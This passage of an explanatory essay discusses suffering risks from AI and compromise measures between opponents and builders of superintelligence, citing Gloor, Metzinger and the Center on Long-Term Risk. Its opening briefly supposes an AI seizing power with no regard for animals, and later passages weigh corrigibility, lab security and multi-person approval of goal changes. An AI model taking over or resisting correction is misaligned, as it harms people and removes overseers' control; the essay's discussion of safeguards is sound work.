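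These rules would affect farms long before they affected other planets. Stewart worries more that an AI, or a few people using one, could take over while caring nothing for animals, and regulations wouldn't constrain a ruler who could ignore the courts. The rules might still help by changing what companies and the public expect of AI before anyone has that much power.

### Measures that both camps could accept

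People who would prefer that nobody built superintelligence and people who hope to build a good one both have reason to prevent an arms race, since hurried developers make more mistakes. Gloor considers careful and cooperative AI development exceptionally good from every moral perspective he discusses. He also expects broad support for AI systems that let people correct them, and for a first powerful system that keeps the peace without trying to carry out everything humans value. These would give opponents of superintelligence time to make their case and supporters a better chance of success. Fail-safe goals should appeal to both groups for the same reason.

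Hardly anyone would object to making AI less cruel. Someone who wants AI to build a galaxy full of happy people loses nothing if that AI isn't vengeful. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how spitefulness, sadism and a desire to punish arise in language models, and how to steer models away from them. Because well-meant measures can backfire, the organisation is also developing ways to check whether its proposals would reduce the risk.

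A narrower version of Metzinger's ban could be part of a compromise. Developers could agree not to create conscious systems deliberately, and to pay for research into which designs might suffer. Most companies could accept this easily, because few customers need software that feels anything. Supporters of digital utopias would have to wait, but they need the same research to create happy minds.

The two camps would also have to agree on who may correct an AI. A system that obeys its operators can be stopped when it starts to do harm, but a sadist who stole it could also give it orders. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore lists better security inside AI laboratories as one of the more reliable ways to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering. Developers could also require several independent people to approve any major change to a system's goals, so that no single thief or dictator could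 make it cruel.
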